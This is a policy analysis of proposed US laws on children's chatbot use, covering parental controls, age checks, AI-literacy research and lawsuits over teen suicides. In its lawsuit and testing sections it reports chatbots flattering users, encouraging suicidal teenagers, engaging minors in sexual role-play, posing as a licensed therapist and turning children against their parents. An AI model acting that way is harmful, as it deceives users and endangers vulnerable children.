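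She considers both methods of checking age bad. If a company asks users their age, children can lie, and if it demands identity documents, some adults lack them and others do not want to show them. Content restrictions probably violate the First Amendment if the government decides what is harmful. If companies have to decide, they may block useful information about eating disorders or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. Children often get round bans, and a teenager who obeys one loses a source of support that is available in the middle of the night.

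Little of this counts against the CHATBOT Act, which would not ban teenagers from using chatbots or expressly require age checks. The only content rules its sponsors describe cover obscene material and suicide, and Ambrose supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. She would also further restrict discussion of suicide with general chatbots that have not met standards for handling the subject safely.

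Her defence of flattery is weaker. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred chatbots that flattered them, even when the advice was bad, and concludes that lawmakers should not ban a feature people like. But if users like flattery that misleads them, companies have a reason to keep supplying it, and a lonely 13-year-old is unlikely to object.

### What ITIF would do instead

Ambrose's main alternative to age checks is a "child flag". Congress would require operating systems to let a parent mark an account on a phone or computer as a child's. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged accounts. The parent would set it once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age. The flag would not help a child whose parents never set it, or who borrowed a friend's phone. But it could make the CHATBOT Act work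 better, because a company that received the flag could hardly deny knowing that the user was a minor.

She would also require chatbots to label paid content in their answers, as the FTC already expects of search engines and influencers. She has less faith in the notices required by the August substitute, which tell users that a chatbot is not human, because she expects users to ignore them as they ignore cookie banners.

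Ambrose is closer to the bill on parental controls than EFF is. She calls the CHATBOT Act "flawed" but says it "rightfully emphasizes parents' role". She writes that legislation should give parents easy tools for adapting a chatbot to their child, such as time limits and restrictions on flattery and rewards. But she also writes about encouraging companies to offer controls, so it is unclear how much she would require. She welcomes the bill's study of how chatbots affect children's social development.

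She objects to the chat log for largely the same reasons as the privacy groups. Her criticism of "government-set time caps" is less convincing, because it applies to the locked limit for teens without family accounts, but in family accounts the parent would set the limit. She also says most platforms already offer such controls, but does not list them.

The ban on targeted advertising troubles her because advertising pays for free services, which matter most to poorer families. The April text would still allow advertisements matched to a user's latest prompt, so companies would lose only part of their advertising income.

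Ambrose does not discuss the bill's consent rule for teens, but she would probably dislike it. She praises the Kim-Husted bill, also called the CHAT Act 2.0, because it dropped an earlier requirement that a parent register a minor's account. Users would state their own age instead, and minors' accounts would have protective settings and a parent's contact details.

Some of ITIF's money comes from companies that the bill would regulate. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, though not OpenAI, among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without giving individual amounts. The list also includes Disney and NBCUniversal, and Ambrose recommends helping copyright owners stop chatbots from misusing characters that children love. The donations don't make her arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to check her claim about what platforms already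 offer.

### What the trade associations want

NetChoice repeated its opposition on the day of the markup in *Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, which objected to "forced" family accounts and said the bill would replace voluntary, flexible controls with rigid federal ones. The association wants digital literacy and "robust parental empowerment" instead. A second release, *Kids’ Safety Bills Hand Washington Bureaucrats New Powers Over Free Speech*, also calls for more money for law enforcement to pursue people who harm children online. That would do little about a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself, because there may be no criminal to pursue.

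In its letter to the committee, CCIA (2026) objected that the CHATBOT Act prescribes particular settings instead of "flexible, outcome-based requirements". Yet in the same letter, CCIA criticized KOSA's duty of care, a very flexible standard, and asked for "clearly defined statutory obligations" instead. A law could define outcomes precisely enough to meet both demands, but CCIA gave no example.

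CCIA also thinks the CHATBOT Act and Markey's bill define chatbots too broadly. For Markey's bill, it suggests a definition covering only AI designed and marketed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. If the CHATBOT Act used that definition, it would probably exempt ChatGPT, the chatbot Matthew Raine's son used. CCIA also wants only the FTC to enforce the rules, and wants it to have to prove actual harm to a consumer. A company could then leave out a required control without penalty until the FTC could show that the omission had harmed someone.

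The letter may also indicate a change in the August substitute. CCIA says that "recent revisions removed the bill's 'primary function' limitation". That sentence follows a passage on Markey's bill and may refer to that bill, but the CHATBOT Act's April text contains the same limitation. If the sponsors removed it, the CHATBOT Act could now cover assistants inside larger products, such as Meta's assistant in Instagram.

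Ambrose writes in her paper that the CHATBOT Act would stop chatbots from implying that they hold a licence to practise in healthcare, insurance or finance, but the sponsors have not mentioned such a rule. Kim's amendments may have added it, since his own bill bars posing as a professional. Or Ambrose may have confused two bills with similar names.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) took a milder position in its letter to the committee, asking for objective duties, a clear knowledge standard and one national standard without opposing the bills outright. Unlike CCIA, it accepts enforcement by state attorneys general as well as the FTC. It opposes private lawsuits, which the CHATBOT Act does not provide for.

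### The LIFT AI Act

ITIF, NetChoice and CCIA all want children to learn more about digital technology, and a separate bill, the Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence (LIFT AI) Act, would support lessons on AI. Schiff and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it in the Senate as S. 4414 on 28 April 2026, the same day as the CHATBOT Act. Representatives Tom Kean Jr. (Republican, New Jersey) and Gabe Amo (Democrat, Rhode Island) had introduced a nearly identical House bill, H.R. 5584, in September 2025.

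The U.S. Senate's *LIFT AI Act* (2026) would allow the National Science Foundation to award competitive grants to universities and nonprofits. The grants would fund research to develop curricula, teaching materials, teacher training and ways to measure learning from kindergarten to grade 12 (roughly ages 5 to 18). The bill defines AI literacy as age-appropriate knowledge and the ability to use AI effectively, interpret its output critically, solve problems in a world with AI and "mitigate potential risks".

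The bill authorises no specific sum, so Congress could pass it without adding any money. The foundation's director "may" make awards through new or existing programmes, but would not have to. No school would have to teach the material. Outside Congress, too, *We Need Research on AI in Schools. The Feds Should Fund It* (Langreo, 2026) covers a report that recommends federal funding for research on AI in schools.

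The LIFT AI Act's opening section is about the workforce, American leadership and competition with "strategic adversaries". Child safety is not the bill's main purpose, and the text never mentions chatbots or emotional attachment. The bill's definition of AI literacy includes risks, so a grant could pay for lessons about companion chatbots, but it could equally be spent on lessons in writing better prompts.

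The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 34 votes to 1, according to the committee's Republicans. The same day it approved a related bill on AI education, with an amendment calling for workshops to identify gaps in research on how classroom AI affects children. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she hoped the House would take up both bills before this Congress ends, but there is no sign of a floor vote. The Senate version went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, which did not include it in the August markup. Like the CHATBOT Act, the LIFT AI Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

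The two bills complement each other. Schiff sponsors both, and the American Federation of Teachers supports both. The CHATBOT Act would impose duties on companies, while the LIFT AI Act could help pupils understand the chatbots they use. A tutoring program developed with a LIFT grant might fall under the CHATBOT Act's exemption for educational products. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026) also lists Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of the LIFT AI Act. The bill is easy for them to endorse because it would impose no duties on companies.

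### Whether lessons change how pupils use chatbots

The best evidence on pupils comes from Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026). *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop given to some classes of 13- to 15-year-olds at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised judging prompts and replies. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers did not tell pupils that half of the prompts each of them received left out important information.

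Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent in the other group. Their final scores were also modestly higher. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the other pupils, which suggests that the workshop had not just made them suspicious of all prompts, though the study did not firmly establish this.

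These results are encouraging for two hours of teaching, but the study has weaknesses. The school timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not reliably predict their behaviour in the test, so a school could not judge a course by asking pupils whether they felt better informed. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school pupils, also found that teenagers generally overestimated their AI literacy.

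There is less evidence on whether lessons change pupils' trust. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, interviewed 36 pupils who had used the chatbot in class. After it gave them false answers, many said they used AI only for subjects they knew well enough to check. They were responding to mistakes they had seen, and their accounts may not match their behaviour.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* had a stronger design, a randomised trial with adults. Average trust in ChatGPT was 2.58 among people who saw an educational animation about using it for health questions, 2.84 among those who saw images instead, and 3.17 in the control group. So teaching can lower trust, at least among adults and for health questions.

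Lessons about AI may not reduce the hours children spend with chatbots. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, but not how much. The finding comes from university students' writing, so it may not apply to a 13-year-old with a companion chatbot. If it does, a time limit would still be useful for a child who had taken the lessons.

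### When a child is attached to a chatbot

None of these studies tested whether a lesson helps a child who treats a chatbot as a friend. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out how to recognise flattery and when not to use AI. If a chatbot agrees with a pupil that her friends secretly dislike her, the reply contains no obvious mistake, and she can't check it in a textbook as she could a wrong answer about photosynthesis.

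According to *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" about a chatbot at the same time. A lesson on how language models work strengthens the first thought but may not change the second.

AI lessons may be least able to help the teenagers most at risk. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked adolescents to read about different chatbots and rate them. They rated the more relational chatbots as more human-like, and adolescents with poorer family and peer relationships and more stress and anxiety were especially drawn to these chatbots. The study measured reactions to written examples, so it does not show that these teenagers would become dependent on chatbots. But a lonely teenager may want a chatbot because it feels human, and a lesson about AI does not give them anyone else to talk to.

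Most pupils may not need this kind of protection. The Chinese pupils mainly used chatbots for schoolwork, and the study did not find strong emotional trust among them. Such pupils may benefit more from learning to question a chatbot's answers than from having a parent read their chat logs.

Ambrose does not expect teaching to be enough for younger children. She writes that children generally cannot fully understand long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, and she wants parental controls until then. Her argument supports family accounts more strongly for a 10-year-old than for a 17-year-old, although an older teenager who reasons well can still be lonely.

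The LIFT AI Act could fund a better test, since its grants would cover methods of evaluating AI literacy. Researchers would need to follow pupils for months to find out whether lessons changed how often they confided in a chatbot, and whether they told an adult when a conversation frightened them.

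## What harm chatbots have done to children, and whether parental controls would have stopped it

Several families have sued over children who died by suicide or became seriously ill after long conversations with chatbots. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a child's death. The best-known cases ended in settlements and others are at an early stage, so most of what the public knows comes from complaints, which give only one side.

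### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleges that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship and that one of them claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. According to Fox News, she told senators that when he wrote about suicide, the chatbot encouraged him instead of directing him to help. Her lawyers also argued that Character.AI had few, if any, ways to tell an adult how often he used it or what he wrote, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

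Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, and Google said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, for the time being, to treat the output as protected speech. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not determine what happened to Setzer.

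On 7 January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). There is no sign that anyone reopened it. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately disclose the terms.

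One of the four was probably the case of Juliana Peralta, whose family lives in Colorado. She was 13 when she opened a Character.AI account, and she died less than three months later, in November 2023. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), her family alleges that she became intensely dependent on a character called "Hero", which used role-play and affirmation to isolate her from them. Her parents also say she repeatedly told the character that she felt suicidal. When they sued, Character.AI expressed sympathy and said it invested heavily in safety.

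Mandi Furniss, whose family also sued Character.AI, told senators that her teenage son became paranoid and homicidal after chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play and turned him against his parents. He needed residential treatment.

The settlements do not show who was right. A company may settle to avoid a damaging trial even if it expects to win, and a family may settle to avoid years of litigation. Because the cases were settled, no jury will weigh the chat records against whatever else was happening in the children's lives.

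### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI four months later. They say he began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. According to Nhando, they allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm as he sent them, some with more than 90 percent confidence, but that the company never ended a session or alerted them. They also allege that OpenAI removed an automatic cut-off for such conversations before it released GPT-4o, the model he used.

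OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. His parents respond that the crisis messages were easy to get past. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can give a helpline number and then carry on the conversation. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission. The case appears to still be pending.

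The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, similarly alleges that ChatGPT talked with him about suicide at length and reinforced his thoughts when it should have interrupted the conversation or passed it to a person.

The family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their case is different because they do not say he was in distress when he turned to ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This supports the family's account only weakly, because police can miss a cause.

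California courts have grouped many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, and the Habib family's lawyers expect their case to join it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but it does not mean the judge has found any of the claims convincing.

### The states' lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

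State attorneys general have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which can be easier to use than a wrongful death claim. A state can win by proving that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the Garcia settlement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual and self-harm content, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. Kentucky also alleges that some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, which would appeal to children far below the service's minimum age of 13. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation.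 No court seems to have ruled on the allegations.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The next day, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out who was a child. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have answered the October suits in court.

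Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that an investigation by several states had identified "potential" consumer protection and privacy violations, which is not a finding that the company broke the law. The states also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors, because those limits are voluntary.

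Character.AI's chat histories became part of the platform's sale. They cover more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Oregon and other states objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete them. On 2 December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A bankruptcy judge must still approve a sale of this kind.

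Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company but lets states go on enforcing their consumer laws. Kentucky could therefore still win its case, though it might collect little.

### Surveys of teenagers who confide in chatbots

The lawsuits concern a small number of children, but surveys show that many more use chatbots for company or advice. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, one in three teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, K-12 Dive reported. This category ranged from conversation practice to friendship, emotional support and romance.

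Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the Government Accountability Office. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people of the same ages in early 2025 and found a lower rate, 13 percent. It was 22 percent among those aged 18 to 21, so the rate among minors must have been below 13 percent. More than nine in ten of those who had sought advice called it helpful, which may be true, though teenagers can also find advice helpful because it agrees with them.

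None of these surveys can show that chatbots cause distress. Suppose a survey found that teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night are lonelier than those who do not. The chatbot might have made them lonely by replacing friends, they might have turned to it because they were already lonely, or bullying at school might have caused both the loneliness and the chatting. A survey that questions each teenager only once cannot tell these explanations apart, because it does not record which came first.

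Kim and colleagues' study suggests that unhappier teenagers are especially drawn to friendly chatbots. The chatbots could still be harmful, since a product can attract unhappy children and then make them feel worse.

The same problem affects the lawsuits. Most American teenagers now use chatbots, so many who reach a crisis will have used one whether or not it contributed. The complaints offer better evidence than chatbot use alone because the families can point to what the chatbot wrote. A jury would still have to decide whether the child would have lived without the chatbot.

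### Tests in which adults posed as teenagers

Researchers can show more directly how a chatbot behaves by posing as teenagers. In 2025 Andrew Clark, a Boston psychiatrist, tried this with ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. He played three troubled adolescents, each of whom proposed two bad ideas, such as avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32 percent), and none opposed all six ideas. The test was small and run by one person, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

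Common Sense Media published a more recent test, of ChatGPT for Teens, in October 2026. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) describes the product as a set of settings and filters for accounts whose users are, or seem to be, between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk and found failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The failure most directly relevant to the CHATBOT Act is that the system did not promptly report unsafe conversations to parents, according to *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026).

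Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations, a figure that probably comes from the same test. Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often warnings fail, but they show that a company can offer alerts and still miss conversations that testers designed to trigger them.

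Brinsa also describes a test from a filing in the Character.AI bankruptcy. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and a character who claimed to be 21 engaged the researcher in a sexual conversation. The company's filter blocked one message but did not end the conversation, and the character then tried to move it to a private chat.

Tests like these show what a chatbot writes when a tester tries to elicit harmful responses, but not how often real teenagers have such conversations or what happens to the teenagers afterwards.

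### What an experiment could show

To find out whether chatbots cause distress, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different kinds or amounts of use and follow them over time. The closest large study was a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

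People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it by the end of the trial. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it beyond a short daily minimum, so this result, like a survey, can't show that heavier use caused the differences. They did randomly assign the type of conversation, which had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

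There appears to be no comparable trial with minors, and assigning children to use a companion chatbot for months would be hard to justify. Researchers could ethically take teenagers who already use chatbots heavily, give half of them a daily time limit, and compare the two groups' sleep, mood and friendships after six months. That would also test one of the CHATBOT Act's main controls. The bill's National Science Foundation study would come only after Congress had chosen the controls.

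### The FTC inquiry

The FTC may have better evidence than any survey. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The companies must explain, among other things, how they enforce their age limits and how they use or share what people tell their companion chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

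In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the report "forthcoming", according to MLex (2026). He said it would bring empirical evidence to a debate that had relied on anecdotes and prominent cases, and he signalled a cautious approach to enforcement. The FTC does not appear to have published the report by early December. EFF wants Congress to wait for the results before legislating, but nobody outside the agency knows how long that would take.

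The FTC has since begun a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers and safety, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). This one could lead to enforcement, but it covers much more than children.

### Whether the bill would have reached these children

The table applies the CHATBOT Act to the five teenagers who died, as if it had been in force when they opened their accounts. It assumes that each company knew the user was a minor. It uses the April text for the accounts and Cruz's description of the August duty to notify parents. Under that description, companies would notify only parents with a family account.

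| Teenager | Did a parent know of the account? | Could a time limit have mattered? | What the chat log might have shown | Would the company have had to notify a parent about suicide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, 14, Character.AI | His mother thought it was like a video game | Possibly | Sexual role-play and suicidal thoughts | Yes, with a family account |
| Peralta, 13, Character.AI | Not clear | Possibly | Dependence on one character and suicidal thoughts | Yes, with a family account |
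| Raine, 16, ChatGPT | Not clear | Possibly | Many messages about suicide | Yes, with a family account |
| Lacey, 17, ChatGPT | Not clear | Possibly | Long conversations about suicide | Yes, with a family account |
| Habib, 15, ChatGPT | Not clear | Probably not much | Philosophical talk about suffering | Not clear |

None of the five was under 13, so the bill's strictest rule, the compulsory family account, would not have applied to any of them. Both services are primarily chatbots, so the bill would have covered them. Its other effects would have depended on whether the parents consented and whether they opened a family account.

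Whether the bill would have helped also depends on whether the company knew the user's age. Nhando writes that the minors in these cases allegedly got access by misrepresenting their ages. If so, the bill might not have covered them. But both services accepted users from the age of 13, so none of the five had to pose as an adult to get in. Any birth date a child entered could settle whether the company knew that child was a minor. The 2.1 million Character.AI accounts registered to minors suggest that many teenagers do give an age under 18, and the company could hardly deny knowing that those users are minors.

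#### Consent

Setzer's case most clearly supports the consent rule. Garcia testified that she thought her son was using "something like a video game". Under the bill, she would at least have received a notice naming the service, and she might have looked it up and refused consent.

Peralta died within three months of opening her account. The notice would have arrived in time to be useful, whereas an occasional review of her apps might well have come too late.

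Requiring parental consent would probably have done less for Raine. When a 16-year-old wants help with chemistry, a parent has good reason to agree, and Raine's parents could not have known from the request that he would later confide in the same chatbot about suicide. OpenAI's terms already required a parent's permission, and the company cites that rule in its defense, but it did not verify that users had permission. The bill would have forced OpenAI to ask the parents.

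#### Time limits

A time limit works best against harm that builds up over long sessions. If their families are right, Setzer and Peralta became attached over weeks or months, and a strict limit might have left more room for friends and sleep. According to Garcia's complaint, she took away Setzer's phone days before he died, and he found it again. A time limit on his account would still have applied, though he could have opened another account with a false age.

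Habib's father, by contrast, described "a few conversations" over three months. Even half an hour a day would have allowed those.

Furniss told senators that a chatbot had encouraged her son's anger at his parents for limiting his screen time. Her testimony suggests a different risk, that a limit a child resents can become another source of conflict at home if a chatbot keeps talking to the child about it. Nothing in the April text would stop a chatbot from taking the child's side. The SAFE KIDS Act's rule against isolating children from their families would come closer to doing so.

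#### The chat log

If the parents had chosen family accounts, the log would almost certainly have contained warning signs in four of the five cases.

It is less certain whether they would have found the signs in time. Raine's parents said after his death that his conversations filled more than 3,000 pages. That is roughly 14 pages a day over about seven months, much of it presumably homework, and few parents would keep up with it. The bill's tools for analysing the log might have helped, since a search for a single word would have found the messages in seconds, but parents who saw no reason to worry would have had no reason to search.

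Habib's log might not have alarmed anyone at first, because a bright 15-year-old who discusses suffering with a chatbot can seem to be merely interested in philosophy. A father who read the whole exchange might have noticed it getting darker, but a weekly summary might have listed only "philosophy" as a topic.

The complaints record conversations that the teenagers believed were private, so nobody can know what they would have written if they had known that a parent could read it. Raine might have kept quiet, used another service or told someone he trusted.

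#### Alerts and the August duties

Alerts could have spared parents from having to read 3,000 pages of chats. Nhando compared the bill with the lawsuits in May and found that it would not have required OpenAI to act on any of Raine's 377 flagged messages. The duty to notify parents, added in August, changes that, at least for parents with a family account.

The duty to refer minors to crisis services would probably have made little difference to Raine, because OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him to them more than 100 times. The notice to parents would have been new. If the allegation about the 377 messages is true, OpenAI's software could already detect the danger, and the company only needed to send the warning. That makes Raine's case the strongest one for the August duties, provided that his parents had a family account.

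The duty to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from assisting suicide is harder to apply. OpenAI would cite its crisis messages as proof of its efforts, while Raine's parents would cite the automatic cut-off that they say the company removed. A court could use that removal as evidence against OpenAI, but the sponsors have not described any duty to end a conversation.

In Setzer's case, the ban on obscene material might have covered some of the alleged sexual role-play, though the legal definition of obscenity is narrow. No provision the sponsors have described would stop a chatbot from acting as a 14-year-old's girlfriend, though Andy Kim's amendments may have added one.

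Habib's case is the hardest for any alert to catch. The Office of Senator Curtis describes a duty to notify that applies when a minor asks about suicide. If Habib only discussed whether life was worth living, a company could reasonably conclude that the duty did not apply. A more sensitive system might catch these conversations, but it would also send alerts about many teenagers reading Camus for school, and parents who get several false alarms may stop opening the alerts.

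Even a timely warning would only have given the parents a chance to act. Setzer's parents had noticed he was withdrawn and already sent him to a therapist. With the chat log, they could have told the therapist what he was writing at night.

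## Whether companies would have to check every user's age

Most of the bill's protections depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor. The sponsors and their critics disagree about what companies would do to find out. Under the text the sponsors sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in April, nothing in the act requires a company to install an age gate or age verification system, or to collect data about anyone's age that it does not already collect "in the normal course of business". Companies also need not ask teens or their parents for government-issued identification to obtain consent.

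EFF acknowledges that the bill disclaims age verification but expects companies to check ages anyway, because they could be liable even if they did not actually know a user was a minor. It predicts that some will ask for identity documents and others will scan faces. The Reason Foundation goes further and calls age verification "a precondition for access", which misdescribes the April text. Roll Call describes the bill as applying to users whom platforms "otherwise know are minors", whereas the GUARD Act lists acceptable proofs of age. So the dispute is about how companies would react to the risk of being sued.

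### What counts as knowing

For services not aimed at children, COPPA applies only when a company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. In 2014, for example, Yelp paid $450,000 after the FTC accused it of accepting registrations from children who had entered birth dates showing they were too young. The FTC would have had a much harder case if those children had entered a false birth year.

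A March amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) goes one step further, counting a company as knowing a user's age if it has actual knowledge or has "acted in willful disregard". A company that deliberately left a teacher's email about a ten-year-old user unopened would probably meet that test, but a merely careless company might not.

The CHATBOT Act goes further still. It covers both actual knowledge and "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so a company could be liable even if nobody there had realised that a user was a minor. A user who asks for help with seventh-grade fractions could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and the company could not fairly be said to know which. But if she also complains for months about her bedtime and mentions her twelfth birthday, it is fairly obvious to anyone who reads the conversations that she is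 a child.

Reason calls this standard vague, but the FTC Act has used the same words since 1975 to decide when a company that breaks an agency rule owes a civil penalty. Courts have asked what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known. In those cases, though, they decide whether the company knew its conduct was unlawful, which is easier to judge from outside than whether it knew that one user among millions was 12.

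The older use of the phrase also affects penalties. The CHATBOT Act would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so to win a penalty the agency would have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. A company that misjudged a user's age in good faith might violate the act without owing the $50,000 or more per violation that Reason mentions, but it could still face a court order and legal costs.

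### How the FTC and the states would judge it

Section 7 requires the FTC and state attorneys general to rely on "competent and reliable evidence" and to consider all the circumstances, including whether "a reasonable and prudent person" would have known that the user was a child or teen. One ambiguous message would therefore not be enough. But section 7 does not list which signals count or specify how hard a company should look for them.

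That omission matters because chatbot companies already hold so much evidence about their users' ages. A company may store a year of a teenager's conversations, which reveal far more about him than a shop learns by selling him a game. Section 7 excuses the company from collecting new data about age, but it does not clearly excuse it from examining the data it has. If an 11-year-old writes "I'm 11" and no employee sees the message, a state could argue that a prudent company would have used software to catch such statements. The company would reply that scanning every conversation for clues about age amounts to age verification.

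A company might also try to learn less about its users' ages. It could delete conversations quickly and stop asking for a birth date at sign-up, since the bill does not require an age gate. But a company that predicts its users' ages creates evidence that a prosecutor could use against it. The test of all the circumstances might cover a company that deliberately avoided learning ages, but the April text does not make this clear.

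### Which duties create the pressure

A company could avoid some of the need to know users' ages by treating everyone alike. It could show every user the label stating that the chatbot is AI, remove badges for everyone and refer any suicidal user to a crisis service.

A company cannot ask every user for parental consent, because some users are adults. Mullin points out in EFF's critique that a company would have to sort people into children under 13, teenagers and parents. A bill that required protective settings for everyone and had no consent rule would give companies much less reason to check ages, but some of those settings would then apply to adults too.

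The timing of the consent rule somewhat reduces the pressure to check ages. A company must get consent before a known teen opens an account, when it usually has no conversations to examine. It knows what the applicant has entered and perhaps what the phone or app store has passed on. If a 15-year-old claims to be 30, the company probably does not know otherwise at that point.

Companies would face more pressure to check ages after sign-up. A company would have to keep a child under 13 out of an ordinary account whenever it learned the child's age. On the day the law took effect, it would also have to close the account of every known teen who lacked parental consent. A cautious company might review all its users beforehand.

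### What happens to the data from an age check

The April text would not forbid companies from asking for identity documents. Its clause on government identification covers only the consent process for teens, not family accounts for younger children or adults who want to prove their age. If a company chose to check documents, section 7 would allow the company and any outside firm running the checks to use and keep the documents only for compliance.

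The company could probably record the date an account holder proved she was over 18, then delete the picture of her driving licence. But the bill doesn't say how many days the company would have to delete it, and state attorneys general could not sue directly over a breach of the limit on keeping such data.

Even under a strict deletion rule, someone can steal identity documents before they are deleted. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that hackers had reached an outside contractor's system and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Some of those users had submitted the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Critics expect the CHATBOT Act to increase the number of such records, and they also object that adults who hand over identity documents can no longer speak anonymously.

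### Whether the August substitute changed this

The sponsors have not said whether section 7 survived the August markup. Neither the Senate Commerce Committee's description of the CHATBOT Act in its record nor its announcement of the vote mentions age checks or the knowledge standard. The best clue is the Senate text of Markey's substitute, which went to the same markup and defines knowledge in the same words as the April CHATBOT Act, so the committee evidently had not abandoned the standard in general. The day before the vote, CCIA was still complaining that the bills relied on "vague, inconsistent" standards.

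The new duties on obscene material and suicide give companies another reason to find out which users are minors, but a company could carry out these duties for all users instead. If the duty to notify parents applies only to family accounts, as Cruz says, it adds little pressure to check ages, because the company already knows that those users are minors.

### How a parent would prove to be a parent

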